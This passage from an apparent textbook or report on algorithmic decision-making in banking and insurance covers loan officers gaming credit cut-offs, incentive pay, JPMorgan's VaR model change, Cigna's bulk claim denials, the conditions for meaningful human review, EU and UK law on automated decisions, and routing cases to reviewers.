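Some rescoring was routine, since even applications with the best rating averaged about 1.5 attempts. The study's figures imply that about 35,000 applications failed at first and that roughly 5,600 of them (16%) passed on the last attempt. Some of these passes must have been due to honest corrections. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), the published version of the study, Berg, Puri and Rocholl found that manipulation was widespread among officers and that low performers manipulated more towards the end of the year. They estimate that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

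Default rates help distinguish manipulation from correction. If officers had only been fixing mistakes, loans that took several attempts should have defaulted about as often as other loans with the same final rating. But when the cut-off was 14, among loans with a final rating of exactly 14, 12.2% of those that took more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.1% of those that took one or two. Two grades above the cut-off, the gap was only half a percentage point. At the hairdresser's bank, a default rate of 7.1% would mean a profit of about £130 a loan, and 12.2% a loss of about £200.

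Repeated attempts can get bad loans approved even when nobody lies. Suppose an officer estimates a customer's living costs, and an applicant who ought to fail has a 40% chance of passing on any one honest estimate. If the officer makes a fresh estimate after each refusal, up to a total of three, the chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. This could explain part of the gap in defaults, but other results suggest manipulation. Defaults were higher when officers spent less time on each attempt, and when they had reduced the customer's debts or costs. An officer can reduce debts or costs by leaving something out, but needs a document to support extra income.

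Inderst used a theoretical model of lending to argue that credit scoring would let banks give loan officers strong incentives without harming the quality of approvals. That argument fails if the same officers also enter the data.

### Volume pay and neglected information

Incentives can also change decisions when every figure in the file is true. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) uses more than 30,000 applications to analyse a new pay scheme that a large US bank tested on small-business loan officers in New England in 2005. About half of the officers moved from a fixed salary to 80% of that salary plus a bonus, while the others kept their fixed salaries. The amount lent counted for half of the bonus formula, and the number of loans and the speed of decisions for a quarter each.

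An officer's group depended on which of two personnel computer systems, left over from a merger, held the officer's records. The assignment was not random, but the two groups had received similar applications and made similar loans the year before.

Officers on the new scheme made 31% more loans, and their loans were about 15% larger. The bank had wanted them to find new customers, but the number of applications barely changed. They approved a larger share of applications, and in 17% of cases they lent more than the customer had requested, compared with about 3.5% in the other group. Their loans defaulted 24% more often (5.2% instead of 4.2%).

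The approved applicants looked no riskier on paper. Officers on the new scheme gave more weight to external credit scores, while their own risk ratings of applicants, which could reflect soft information, no longer had a detectable effect on approvals. Agarwal and Ben-David infer that these officers ignored unfavourable soft information. The researchers could not observe that information directly, however, and some of the extra defaults came from the larger loans. A model fitted to the bank's 2004 data no longer predicted defaults reliably for this group. It failed mainly on loans larger than the customer had requested, which had been rare in 2004.

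Two of the bank's safeguards did not prevent any of this. Officers could lose their place in the scheme if reviewers found more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory, and branch managers, whose pay depended on how credit decisions turned out, sat on the committees that approved loans. Reviewers and managers cannot easily notice a worrying remark from an interview if the officer never passes it on. Monthly monitoring of defaults worked better. Early in 2006 the risk managers reported more defaults than expected, and the bank cancelled the scheme.

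### The prospect of a score

BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses, paid its staff partly for loan volume and partly for how well their loans performed. In a trial, credit scores made the bank's credit committees work harder. Each committee consisted of the loan officer who had visited the applicant, the branch manager and one or two specialists. A committee that could not reach a decision referred the case to a regional manager or sent the officer to collect more information, and both were costly.

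In *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2015) describe a four-month experiment with committees in eight branches. They randomly divided the applications into three groups. The committees saw no score for the first group and saw the score from the start for the second. For the third, they made a provisional decision, knowing that they would see the score immediately afterwards.

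Without scores, committees failed to decide 11% of cases. Scores reduced that share by 4.6 percentage points, or about 42%, and committees spent 16% longer on each application. When committees had to make a provisional decision before seeing the score, about three quarters of the improvement was already present in that decision. That fraction is imprecise, but the committees almost never changed their minds after seeing the score, which used only information already in the file. Committees therefore seem to have responded more to the prospect of a score than to its content.

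Paravisini and Schoar could not establish why. Committee members' pay did not depend on the score, so they may have worried about looking careless compared with it, or felt safer making a difficult decision that the score might support. The result contrasts with Dell'Acqua's experiment, in which recruiters put in less effort when they had a better tool. BancaMia's score estimated risk but did not recommend a decision, so the committee still had to decide.

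Loan officers also had less reason to alter the data because there was no cut-off to pass. Borrowers' scores did not change noticeably during the pilot, and the researchers saw no sign that the scores had become worse at predicting default. But four months may be too short for staff to learn how to influence a new score. Defaults did not change measurably in the experiment, although a comparison with similar branches elsewhere suggested that scores reduced defaults.

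### JPMorgan's change of risk model

Traders' risk limits are the counterpart to the credit cut-off. Banks often express these limits as value at risk (VaR), a model's estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in 20. A trader over the limit can reduce their positions, ask for a higher limit or, if the bank allows it, measure the risk with a different model.

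In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office exceeded its VaR limit on four consecutive days. Its trader Bruno Iksil, whom the press later called the "London Whale", had built up very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. According to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, the office responded by adopting a new VaR model on 30 January, which immediately appeared to halve its VaR. The bank soon discovered that staff had not implemented the new model properly and returned to the old one.

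Suppose a desk has a VaR limit of $100 million and a VaR of $110 million under the old model. It has to cut its positions by about 9%. If a new model halves the VaR to $55 million, the desk can increase its positions by about 80% before it reaches the limit, assuming VaR grows in proportion to the positions.

It is less clear that JPMorgan's traders used the extra room because of the model. Treasury & Risk's *Iksil Took Big Risks for Years* (2012) reports that David Hendler, an analyst at CreditSights, thought they might have, but he was speculating. The traders and their managers disregarded several other risk limits in the same quarter, so an accurate VaR might not have stopped them either.

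According to an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator, JPMorgan told investors on 10 May 2012 that it had lost about $2 billion, and stated in its quarterly report that its disclosure controls were effective. A US Senate subcommittee later put the losses at $6.2 billion or more. It found that the office had "manipulated models" and misstated the value of its positions to hide losses, as Investment Executive's *JPMorgan misled investors, regulators* reports. A bank may have good reason to replace a model that overstates risk, but when the people who have exceeded a limit adopt a model that brings them back within it, someone independent needs to confirm that reason before the bank relies on the new figures.

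### Controls on data, models and pay

A bank can prevent many false entries by taking data directly from sources that officers do not control. In Berg and colleagues' study, among applications that failed at first, the part of the rating based on income, costs, assets and debts improved significantly between the first and last attempts, while the parts based on the credit bureau and the customer's accounts hardly changed. Where officers have to type in a figure, the system can lock it after the first score and require a reason and a document for any change. It should keep every score, the old and new values, the time of each change and the name of the person who made it.

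With those records, the bank can count each officer's resubmissions and look for quick changes that reduce debts or costs. But once officers know about the counts, some will alter the data before the first score. Berg and colleagues detected the pattern partly because officers did not know any system kept their earlier attempts.

The bank therefore also needs a test for bunching, meaning an unusual number of applications just above the cut-off. Suppose it expects 2,000 applications to divide evenly between two narrow bands on either side of the cut-off, and finds 1,150 above and 850 below. The standard deviation is about 22, so an excess of 150 is almost certainly not due to chance. If a single officer has 12 applications above and 8 below, the excess could easily be due to chance.

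Comparing the same grades before and after a change in the cut-off is a safer way to check for bunching than assuming that the grades on either side should be equally common. They often differ for other reasons. In Berg and colleagues' data, first ratings of 11 outnumbered first ratings of 12 by 1.7 to 1 when the cut-off lay between them, but the ratio had already been 1.6 to 1 when the cut-off was at 14. The first ratings showed no bunching in a formal test.

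Someone who does not gain from a loan should check the data used to decide on it. This is easy with a payslip but hard with information that only the loan officer has seen. A BancaMia officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunchtime, which a colleague at a desk can't verify. The bank can send someone else to repeat a random sample of visits. For risk models, a team outside the trading desk should run the old and new versions side by side. If the new version halves the measured risk, the bank can halve the desk's risk limit until that team has explained the difference.

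Tying pay to loan quality reduces a loan officer's temptation to alter inputs. Suppose the hairdresser's bank gives an officer 10% of the profit on each loan and charges her 10% of each loss, so that she gains £60 when a customer repays and loses £600 when one defaults. She breaks even at a default rate of about 9%, as the bank does. But her pay would depend heavily on luck. With 100 loans and a 7% risk of default on each, she would expect £1,380, and luck could easily raise or lower that by £1,700. A bank would have to pool results across a team or several years, and delay part of the bonus until the loans have had time to default.

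### A true error just below the cut-off

Suppose a nurse earns £2,900 a month, but her loan application mistakenly lists £2,090. The model estimates her default risk at 10%, just above the cut-off, and recommends declining her. The loan officer notices the mistake and corrects it, which lowers the estimate to 8% and changes the recommendation to approval. This correction has most of the signs of manipulation, because the officer resubmitted the application minutes after a refusal, changed a figure in the customer's favour, got a result just below the cut-off and earned a bonus.

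A bank that banned all changes after the first score would turn away a sound customer and give up an expected profit of £72. The ban would also tempt the officer to override the recommendation and give a vague reason. The bank would do better to have her attach the payslip and ask a colleague with no stake in the loan to make the change. The colleague should check the other entries too, because an officer who wants to approve the loan has little reason to look for a missing car payment. If the corrected data still support the loan, the approval follows the recommendation and should not count towards the officer's override rate.

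The nurse's application will still add to the officer's count of resubmissions and to the cluster of applications just above the cut-off. Officers look hardest for mistakes in applications that have just failed, so even an honest bank should expect some resubmissions and some clustering. To check whether officers are also deliberately altering inputs, the bank can compare a random sample of approved applications with their documents. If errors that favour the customer appear in 3% of applications in the safer grades but 12% of those just above the cut-off, typing mistakes are unlikely to explain the difference.

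## What makes human review meaningful

The officer who corrected the nurse's income needed information (the payslip), time to open it, the skill to see how the wrong figure affected the recommendation, the authority to have the application rescored, and an incentive to take the trouble. A review is meaningful when the reviewer has all five. If one had been missing, the bank would have turned the nurse away, however good the other four were.

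### How each missing condition defeats a review

Suppose the bank keeps payslips in a system that the officer can't open. Her screen shows an income of £2,090, a default estimate of 10% and a recommendation to decline. Even if she is experienced, unhurried and free to approve the loan, she can't discover that £810 of income is missing. If the payslip is on her screen but she has only 21 seconds for the file, she probably won't scroll down to it.

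An officer with the payslip and plenty of time may still lack the skill the review requires. She may notice both the typed income and the figure on the payslip, but conclude that the typed one makes no difference because she believes the model reads incomes from payslips. She can read a payslip but doesn't know where the model gets its data, and more training in lending would not teach her this.

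The officer may understand exactly what went wrong and still lack the authority to correct it. Her bank may only let her confirm a refusal or refer it to a central team that takes three weeks, by which time the nurse has borrowed elsewhere. Even without a formal rule, a manager can take away her authority in practice by questioning every approval below the cut-off but never a refusal.

The last condition is that officers have an incentive to correct errors. Suppose the bank pays its officers £1 for each file they close, and an ordinary file takes 90 seconds. Correcting the nurse's file takes 15 minutes, so the officer earns £1 in the time she could have earned £10 by closing ten others. If she turns away a good customer instead, nobody is likely to ask her about it.

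Retraining an officer who lacked the payslip, the time or the authority would achieve nothing. The bank has to change her job.

The five conditions set a ceiling on d, the share of the algorithm's errors that a reviewer corrects. If each condition holds independently in 90% of cases, all five hold in 0.9⁵, or 59%. If reviewers have enough time in only 20% of cases and the other four conditions still hold in 90%, the ceiling falls to 13%. Perfect training would then raise it to about 15%, while doubling the share of cases with enough time would raise it to 26%. In practice the conditions are not independent, since a skilled reviewer needs less time, but banks still gain most by improving the weakest one. That may not be training, although training is often the easiest to buy.

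### The time for each case

Time is the one condition that a bank can check with a division before it hires anyone. If ten reviewers each work seven hours a day on 12,000 cases, the time for each case is

10 × 7 × 3,600 / 12,000 = 21 seconds.

That includes opening the file and recording the decision. If those take 11 seconds, the reviewer has 10 seconds to read and think.

If a full check takes 12 minutes, the ten reviewers can fully check 350 cases a day, or about 3% of the 12,000. Checking them all would take 343 reviewers. Ten reviewers therefore can't meaningfully review every case, even if the bank's procedures require it. If they approve all 12,000, they will have approved most of them without a full check.

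Reviewers with the same average time per case can also divide their time very differently. A reviewer with seven hours for 1,200 cases who spends 12 minutes on each of 30 has one hour left for the other 1,170, or about three seconds each. Her average is 21 seconds, the same as that of a colleague who spends 21 seconds on every case and may never complete a full check.

### Cigna's bulk denials

The time given to each case became a public issue at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) described a system called PXDX, in which an algorithm flagged claims for tests or procedures that Cigna did not consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off on the refusals in batches. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records.

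US insurance laws and regulations require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons. Internal documents seen by Rucker and colleagues indicated that Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time, whereas spending five minutes on each claim would have taken about 25,000 hours.

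One doctor refused about 60,000 claims in a month. Even if he had spent 160 working hours on nothing else, he would have had less than ten seconds for each. The 1.2-second figure is an average over batches, so doctors did not necessarily look at each claim for that long. A former Cigna doctor quoted in NextDraft's *Cigna Na Na Na Na* said it took ten seconds to submit 50 claims.

These reviewers were qualified doctors and apparently had the formal authority to approve or reject a claim, but this did not help the patients, because the doctors had no time and did not open the file. The figures do not show how many of the refusals were wrong. Some of the mismatched claims were presumably for tests that the patient's plan did not cover, but a doctor who never opened the file could not have distinguished them from claims with the wrong diagnosis code.

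In a written response to ProPublica, which published the investigation with The Capitol Forum, Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the system let it approve correctly coded claims automatically. That is a good reason to automate approvals, which harm no patient and do not need a doctor's signature, but it does not explain how a doctor could review a refusal in a second.

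*Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that members of Cigna plans asked a federal court in California on 30 October 2026 to let them sue as a class of 3 million people. They allege that the insurer unlawfully used an automated tool to deny their claims. A ruling on the request would decide whether they can sue together, not whether Cigna broke the law.

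### The FSB's practice on human oversight

In its June 2026 consultation draft, the FSB calls human oversight meaningful if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. To be able to intervene, they need information, time and skill. The FSB contrasts this with oversight that is nominal or exists only to satisfy a compliance checklist. Its example of a decision that may suit human-in-the-loop review is the approval of a health insurance claim, because accuracy matters more than speed.

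The draft also suggests how an institution can create these conditions. Staff need to be able to assess the system's outputs and understand its limits. Performance measures should reward the quality of their oversight decisions. The institution should track overrides, look for patterns in them and use what it learns to improve the algorithm and the review. After deployment, people who did not help design the system should monitor it. The institution should also check whether the overseers are effective.

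The final report appeared on 15 October 2026. It keeps human oversight as the tenth of 12 voluntary practices that institutions can adapt to their size and risks (DIGIT, *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services*, 2026). The intensity of oversight should depend on the importance and risk of each use, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is (InfoCom, *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents*, 2026). CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final version calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses and strengthens the advice on AI agents.

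The June draft lists six common forms of oversight.

| Form | What people do | The FSB's example or suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Health insurance claims |
| AI-in-the-loop | Stay in control while AI helps them to monitor | Staff respond to automated alerts |
| Human-on-the-loop | Intervene periodically or when necessary | A chatbot passes frustrated customers to staff |
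| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the system has and set its limits | Highly autonomous systems, such as AI agents |
| Kill switch | Stop the system or restrict what it does | Algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Hear appeals and put wrong outcomes right | Customers appeal against refused loans |

An institution will usually need several of these forms because they address different problems. A kill switch can stop a faulty model from refusing more applicants, but it doesn't reverse earlier refusals. An applicant who has already been refused can get the loan through an appeal, though this may leave the fault in place for everyone else. Both kill switches and appeals depend on the five conditions. The person in charge of the kill switch needs current figures on the system's errors and enough authority to stop a process that makes money. Someone who hears appeals needs access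 to evidence that the first decision didn't take into account.

Financial firms reported already using many of these safeguards, including monitoring, backup systems, soft blocks, hard blocks and kill switches, in a 2025 survey by EY and the Institute of International Finance, a trade body, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Their reports do not establish that staff can use the safeguards well.

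The FCA found gaps in authority when it reviewed how firms adopt AI. Some had put AI tools into use before deciding who was responsible for them, so they had no clear route for escalating risks or challenging decisions. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA published these findings on 19 October 2026 and proposed no new rules. The FCA's examples of good practice included meaningful human oversight instead of box-ticking. A loan officer at one of these firms might correct the nurse's file and notice that the same data entry form was producing other errors, but have nobody to report them to.

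### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

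Whether a person took a real part in the decision therefore has legal consequences. The European data protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018) state that a firm can't avoid Article 22 by inventing a role for a person. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An officer who approves every refusal without opening a file does not meet that standard, so the refusals remain automated decisions.

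The Court of Justice of the EU extended the reach of Article 22 in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, had calculated the probability that a woman would make her payments, and a lender had refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA about the score, it described its method only in general terms and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It was concerned that applicants would face a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted. They could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender would not know how SCHUFA had produced the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it under the rules on automated decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal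 in almost all cases.

A score can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a person acts on it afterwards. Suppose a bank buys its scores from a credit bureau, and its staff decline 297 of every 300 applicants below the cut-off. The bureau's score very likely counts as a decision. If staff decline 270 after telephoning each applicant, the answer is less clear, because the Court set no percentage. Unlike SCHUFA's customers, a bank that calculates its own scores makes both the score and the final decision, so it mainly has to consider whether its officers' involvement is real.

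The share of applicants that staff decline is an imperfect guide to how carefully staff work, since a careful reviewer and a careless one can decline the same share. To show that its reviewers are really involved, a bank would need other evidence, such as what they opened, what they found and how often they caught known errors.

The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, from February 2025, expanded the information that applicants can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. Customers need such an explanation to use their right to contest a decision, because they can't point out a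 wrong income figure if they don't know that the bank used it.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 to let a firm rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the same decision. If that became law, lenders could more easily justify automated decisions and would have less reason to add a nominal reviewer. Applicants would keep the right to ask for human intervention.

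### The British test and the EU AI Act

The UK has moved further in that direction with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces the British version of Article 22 and treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, so a credit score counts. The Act does not set a minimum review time or list the five conditions, but ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

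British lenders can make significant automated decisions more freely than before, unless the decisions rely on especially sensitive data, such as health records. They must tell customers about these decisions, let them comment and contest, and provide human intervention on request. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it. A British bank therefore has little legal reason to have a nominal reviewer approve every refusal. It could call the refusals automated and have the reviewers handle customers' objections instead.

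Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that assess the creditworthiness of individuals and those used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not those that detect financial fraud. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. The oversight measures must suit the risk and the context, and Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision.

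Article 26 requires the institution that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These articles clearly cover information, skill and authority. They do not explicitly mention time or incentives, though a reviewer with 21 seconds per case would struggle to provide the effective oversight that Article 14 requires.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so a bank that waits for the AI Act before giving its reviewers more time may be making automated decisions without the safeguards that Article 22 requires.

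### Ben Green's argument against oversight requirements

All these laws assume that an institution can arrange effective oversight with enough effort. Green (2022) disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 policies. He writes about government algorithms, which help decide matters such as welfare benefits and prison sentences, but much of his argument also applies to banks.

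Some policies let an agency use a risky algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. Green argues that the case for using the algorithm then depends on that person catching its mistakes, which people cannot do reliably. They follow wrong advice and override correct advice, and neither explanations nor training has dependably solved the problem.

He concludes from these two claims that the policies do not provide the promised protection, and he argues that they also do harm. An agency can answer criticism of a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, so it has less reason to fix the algorithm or do without it. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on that person instead of the managers and vendors who chose and built the system.

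The experiments with the German bankers and the European Commission's professionals support Green's claim about people's ability to oversee algorithms. But microloan evaluators with rich information and LendingClub staff who verified borrowers added something to the algorithm, so the claim is too strong if it means that people can never provide effective oversight. Good evidence supports the weaker claim that people usually fail when they have nothing to add to the algorithm's data, and an institution should not assume that its own reviewers are an exception.

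There is less direct evidence that oversight rules make flawed systems acceptable. To test this, researchers would have to know what institutions would have done without the rules. In Cigna's case, if the law had demanded proof that doctors examined each file, a signature would not have been enough, and the company would have had to hire more doctors or refuse fewer claims. Without any requirement for a doctor's review, it could have refused the same claims automatically. The requirement did little for those patients beyond giving them grounds to challenge what Cigna had done.

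The harm that Green describes also depends on whether review replaces other safeguards. A bank that validates its credit model, monitors the results and adds a reviewer has not used the reviewer as an excuse to skip other checks. The AI Act likewise sets requirements for data, accuracy and risk management that are separate from human oversight. Green's argument applies more strongly to a tool that nobody has tested properly because a person "always checks the output". Generative tools are likely to be used this way, since their errors are harder to measure and the OCC's 2026 guidance on model risk does not cover them.

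Some regulators share part of his doubt. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB consider it more important for firms to retain overall accountability. Accountability at the top removes the convenient excuse, but does not by itself ensure that anyone catches the nurse's wrong income.

Green would shift the burden of proof to the institution. A government agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case before it could go ahead. Private banks have no equivalent public process, but their boards and supervisors could ask for the same evidence.

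### Appeals, dignity and rare cases

Another reply to Green is that review has purposes besides raising accuracy across thousands of cases, such as letting people appeal. A nurse who appeals can bring her payslip, giving the reviewer information that neither the algorithm nor the first reviewer had. Appeals also help select which cases to review, because someone with evidence of a mistake has more reason to object than someone the bank refused correctly.

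Appeals correct only the errors that people challenge. If 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong and one in ten of those applicants appeals, only five of the mistakes reach a person who could correct them. If six in ten appeal, 30 do. Former Cigna employees told Rucker and colleagues that the company knew many patients would pay a bill to avoid the trouble of appealing. Customers also rarely appeal against a mistake in their favour, so a lender can't use appeals to find the loans it should have declined.

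Dignity is a reason for human review that does not depend on accuracy. A person whom a bank refuses a mortgage may want to explain herself to someone who can listen, respond and take responsibility for the answer. She can reasonably value this even if an algorithm would make fewer mistakes, much as a defendant values a hearing when the evidence is overwhelming. Green's evidence on accuracy does not undermine this interest in being heard. The interest does not support nominal review either, because a doctor who clicks through 50 refusals in ten seconds has not listened to anyone. Pretending that someone has considered a person's case may be worse than admitting the lack of review.

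People may also be needed for cases that the algorithm's data never covered. After a flood, hundreds of sound businesses may show the same collapse in sales, and a model trained on ordinary years will treat them all as failing, while a person who has seen the news will know why sales fell. But reviewers tend to notice less when errors are rare, so a bank should not expect someone on her 900th routine file to be alert to the exception. It would do better to have someone investigate the sudden rise in refusals from one town and give that person the authority to suspend the model there.

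None of these purposes requires a person to approve all 12,000 cases. If a trial shows that reviewers with 21 seconds per case do not improve the decisions, a bank can stop claiming that they do and treat the decisions as automated. In the EU, it would need one of the exceptions in Article 22, and in both the EU and the UK it would have to offer human intervention to customers who ask for it. Its ten reviewers could then together handle 350 appeals a day, with 12 minutes for each.

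## Choosing which cases people see and how they see them

If a bank's reviewers can check 350 cases a day and 12,000 arrive, the bank has to choose which 350 they see. Relying on appeals leaves that choice to customers. To catch errors that nobody complains about, the bank needs a routing rule that picks cases before the decisions take effect.

### Uncertainty, value and human advantage

Many firms send people the cases that an algorithm is unsure about. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an online retailer that scores each purchase from 0 to 1,000 for the risk of fraud. The retailer automatically approves purchases that score below 500, which make up 82% of purchases, and declines those above 617, another 3%. Fraud analysts review the purchases in between, along with some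 that separate rules pick out.

Routing by value sends a case to a person when a mistake would be expensive. For example, every loan above £50,000 might go to a senior officer. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) similarly matches the form of oversight to the risk of each use, and suggests human-on-the-loop monitoring for fraud detection. But the possible loss also varies within a single use, since one fraudulent payment may be £60 and the next £20,000.

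A bank can also send a case to a person when that person would probably make a better decision than the algorithm.

| Payment | Chance of fraud | Chance that a reviewer would catch the fraud | Expected saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60 to an online shop | 30% | 50% | £9 |
| £20,000 to a regular supplier | 1% | 10% | £20 |
| £2,000 to a new payee | 10% | 80% | £160 |

If a review costs £30, the £2,000 payment is worth reviewing because the reviewer can call the customer and ask who the payee is. The £60 payment is the most uncertain and the £20,000 payment is the largest, but neither is worth reviewing at that cost.

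Reviewers can't reduce some of the uncertainty in an algorithm's estimates. An algorithm might estimate, for example, that a salon has an 11% chance of defaulting on a loan. If it has records from thousands of similar salons, the remaining uncertainty is mostly about events nobody can foresee, such as an illness. With records from only a dozen, the algorithm may be wrong about this kind of business, and a loan officer who knows the trade could improve on the estimate.

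### Reviewing 1,000 cases or all 10,000

Suppose an algorithm makes 10,000 recommendations and marks 1,000 of them as uncertain. It is wrong on 20% of the uncertain ones and 3% of the rest, so without review, 200 + 270 = 470 decisions are wrong.

The bank has 200 hours of reviewers' time. If reviewers spend 12 minutes on each uncertain case, they correct 70% of the errors and overturn 3% of the correct recommendations. If they spread those hours over all 10,000 cases, they have 72 seconds for each and correct only 20% of the errors, but still overturn 3% of the correct recommendations.

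| Review | Hours | Errors corrected | Right recommendations spoiled | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 470 |
| Careful, uncertain 1,000 only | 200 | 140 | 24 | 354 |
| Hurried, all 10,000 | 200 | 94 | 286 | 662 |
| Careful, all 10,000 | 2,000 | 329 | 286 | 427 |

Hurried review of every case leads to more errors than no review. Even with ten times as many reviewers checking every case carefully, a bank would make more errors than if it reviewed only the uncertain cases. In the 9,000 cases that aren't uncertain, careful reviewers correct 189 errors but wrongly change 262 correct recommendations. By the earlier error formula, careful review reduces errors only where more than about 4% of recommendations are wrong.

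The benefit also depends on whether reviewers can correct the errors in the uncertain group. If the outcomes of those cases depended mostly on luck and reviewers corrected only 10% of the errors, they would fix 20 wrong decisions but make 24 correct ones wrong. A bank should measure the correction rate on a sample before it assigns staff to that group. The microloan experiments suggest that cases with contradictory features may be better to review than cases with borderline scores.

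### Learning to defer

With a method called "learning to defer", a bank trains a model on past decisions to predict when a given reviewer will be right, and sends her the cases she is more likely than the algorithm to get right. Simpler methods use only the algorithm's confidence, so they may send a difficult case to a reviewer who is even less likely to get it right.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, designed a version of learning to defer for fraud alerts. One model estimates the probability that an alert is fraud. Another estimates the probability that each analyst would decide it correctly. An assignment program then divides a batch of alerts, such as a day's work, between the analysts and the algorithm, searching for the highest total probability of correct decisions without giving any analyst more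 alerts than she can handle. Both models give more weight to expensive errors during training.

Because analysts have limited capacity, an alert will not always go to the person best suited to it. Suppose two analysts, Priya and Tom, each have time for one alert, and the models estimate the following chances of a right decision.

| | Algorithm | Priya | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert 1 | 70% | 95% | 90% |
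| Alert 2 | 75% | 90% | 60% |

Priya is the best choice for both alerts. If she takes Alert 1, where she is strongest, the algorithm is the best remaining choice for Alert 2, and the expected number of right decisions is 0.95 + 0.75 = 1.70. If Tom takes Alert 1 and Priya takes Alert 2, the expected number is 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80.

Alves and colleagues tested their system on a million artificial applications for bank accounts, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. Nine simulated analysts reviewed the alerts. The researchers created six scenarios by varying the number of alerts and the relative cost of errors, and reported that the system reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It clearly beat an earlier learning-to-defer method in five scenarios. In the sixth, it did no better than assigning alerts at random.

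Alves (2023) created 50 simulated analysts for *FiFAR* because there was no public dataset for testing learning to defer on fraud alerts. The simulated analysts' mistakes follow a formula, which another model can learn. Real analysts get tired, gain experience and change jobs, so their mistakes are probably harder to predict. In medicine, where public test data exist, *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) found that a standard version of the method performed relatively weakly on chest X-rays, and that a version offering the human expert optional guidance from the AI did better.

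A bank's records may lack the data the method needs, because fraud analysts usually see only the cases about which the algorithm is least confident, and nobody knows how they would have decided the rest (*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, 2022). The system by Alves and colleagues needs less data because it can learn from past alerts that were each decided by only one analyst, but it still learns only about the kinds of cases that analysts have seen.

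Routing can also make good analysts look worse than they are, because the best analyst may have a higher error rate than a colleague with easy alerts if she gets the hardest ones. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving each analyst some alerts at random, to compare analysts fairly and provide fresh data for retraining. They also advise against training the algorithm to specialise in the cases it will keep, because it would then perform badly on the cases it normally passes to analysts whenever they were absent.

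### Withholding the recommendation or adding a warning

When an uncertain case reaches a reviewer, the bank has to decide whether to show her the algorithm's recommendation. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to handle such cases under UK law, with consumer credit as one example. In selective abstention, the system withholds an uncertain prediction and the loan officer decides without it. In selective friction, the loan officer sees the prediction with a yellow flag warning that it is uncertain. The comparison is a legal argument about hypothetical cases, not an experiment.

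Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy. For a default probability of p, this is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 50%. A bank that set the threshold at 0.9 would treat estimates between about 32% and 68% as uncertain.

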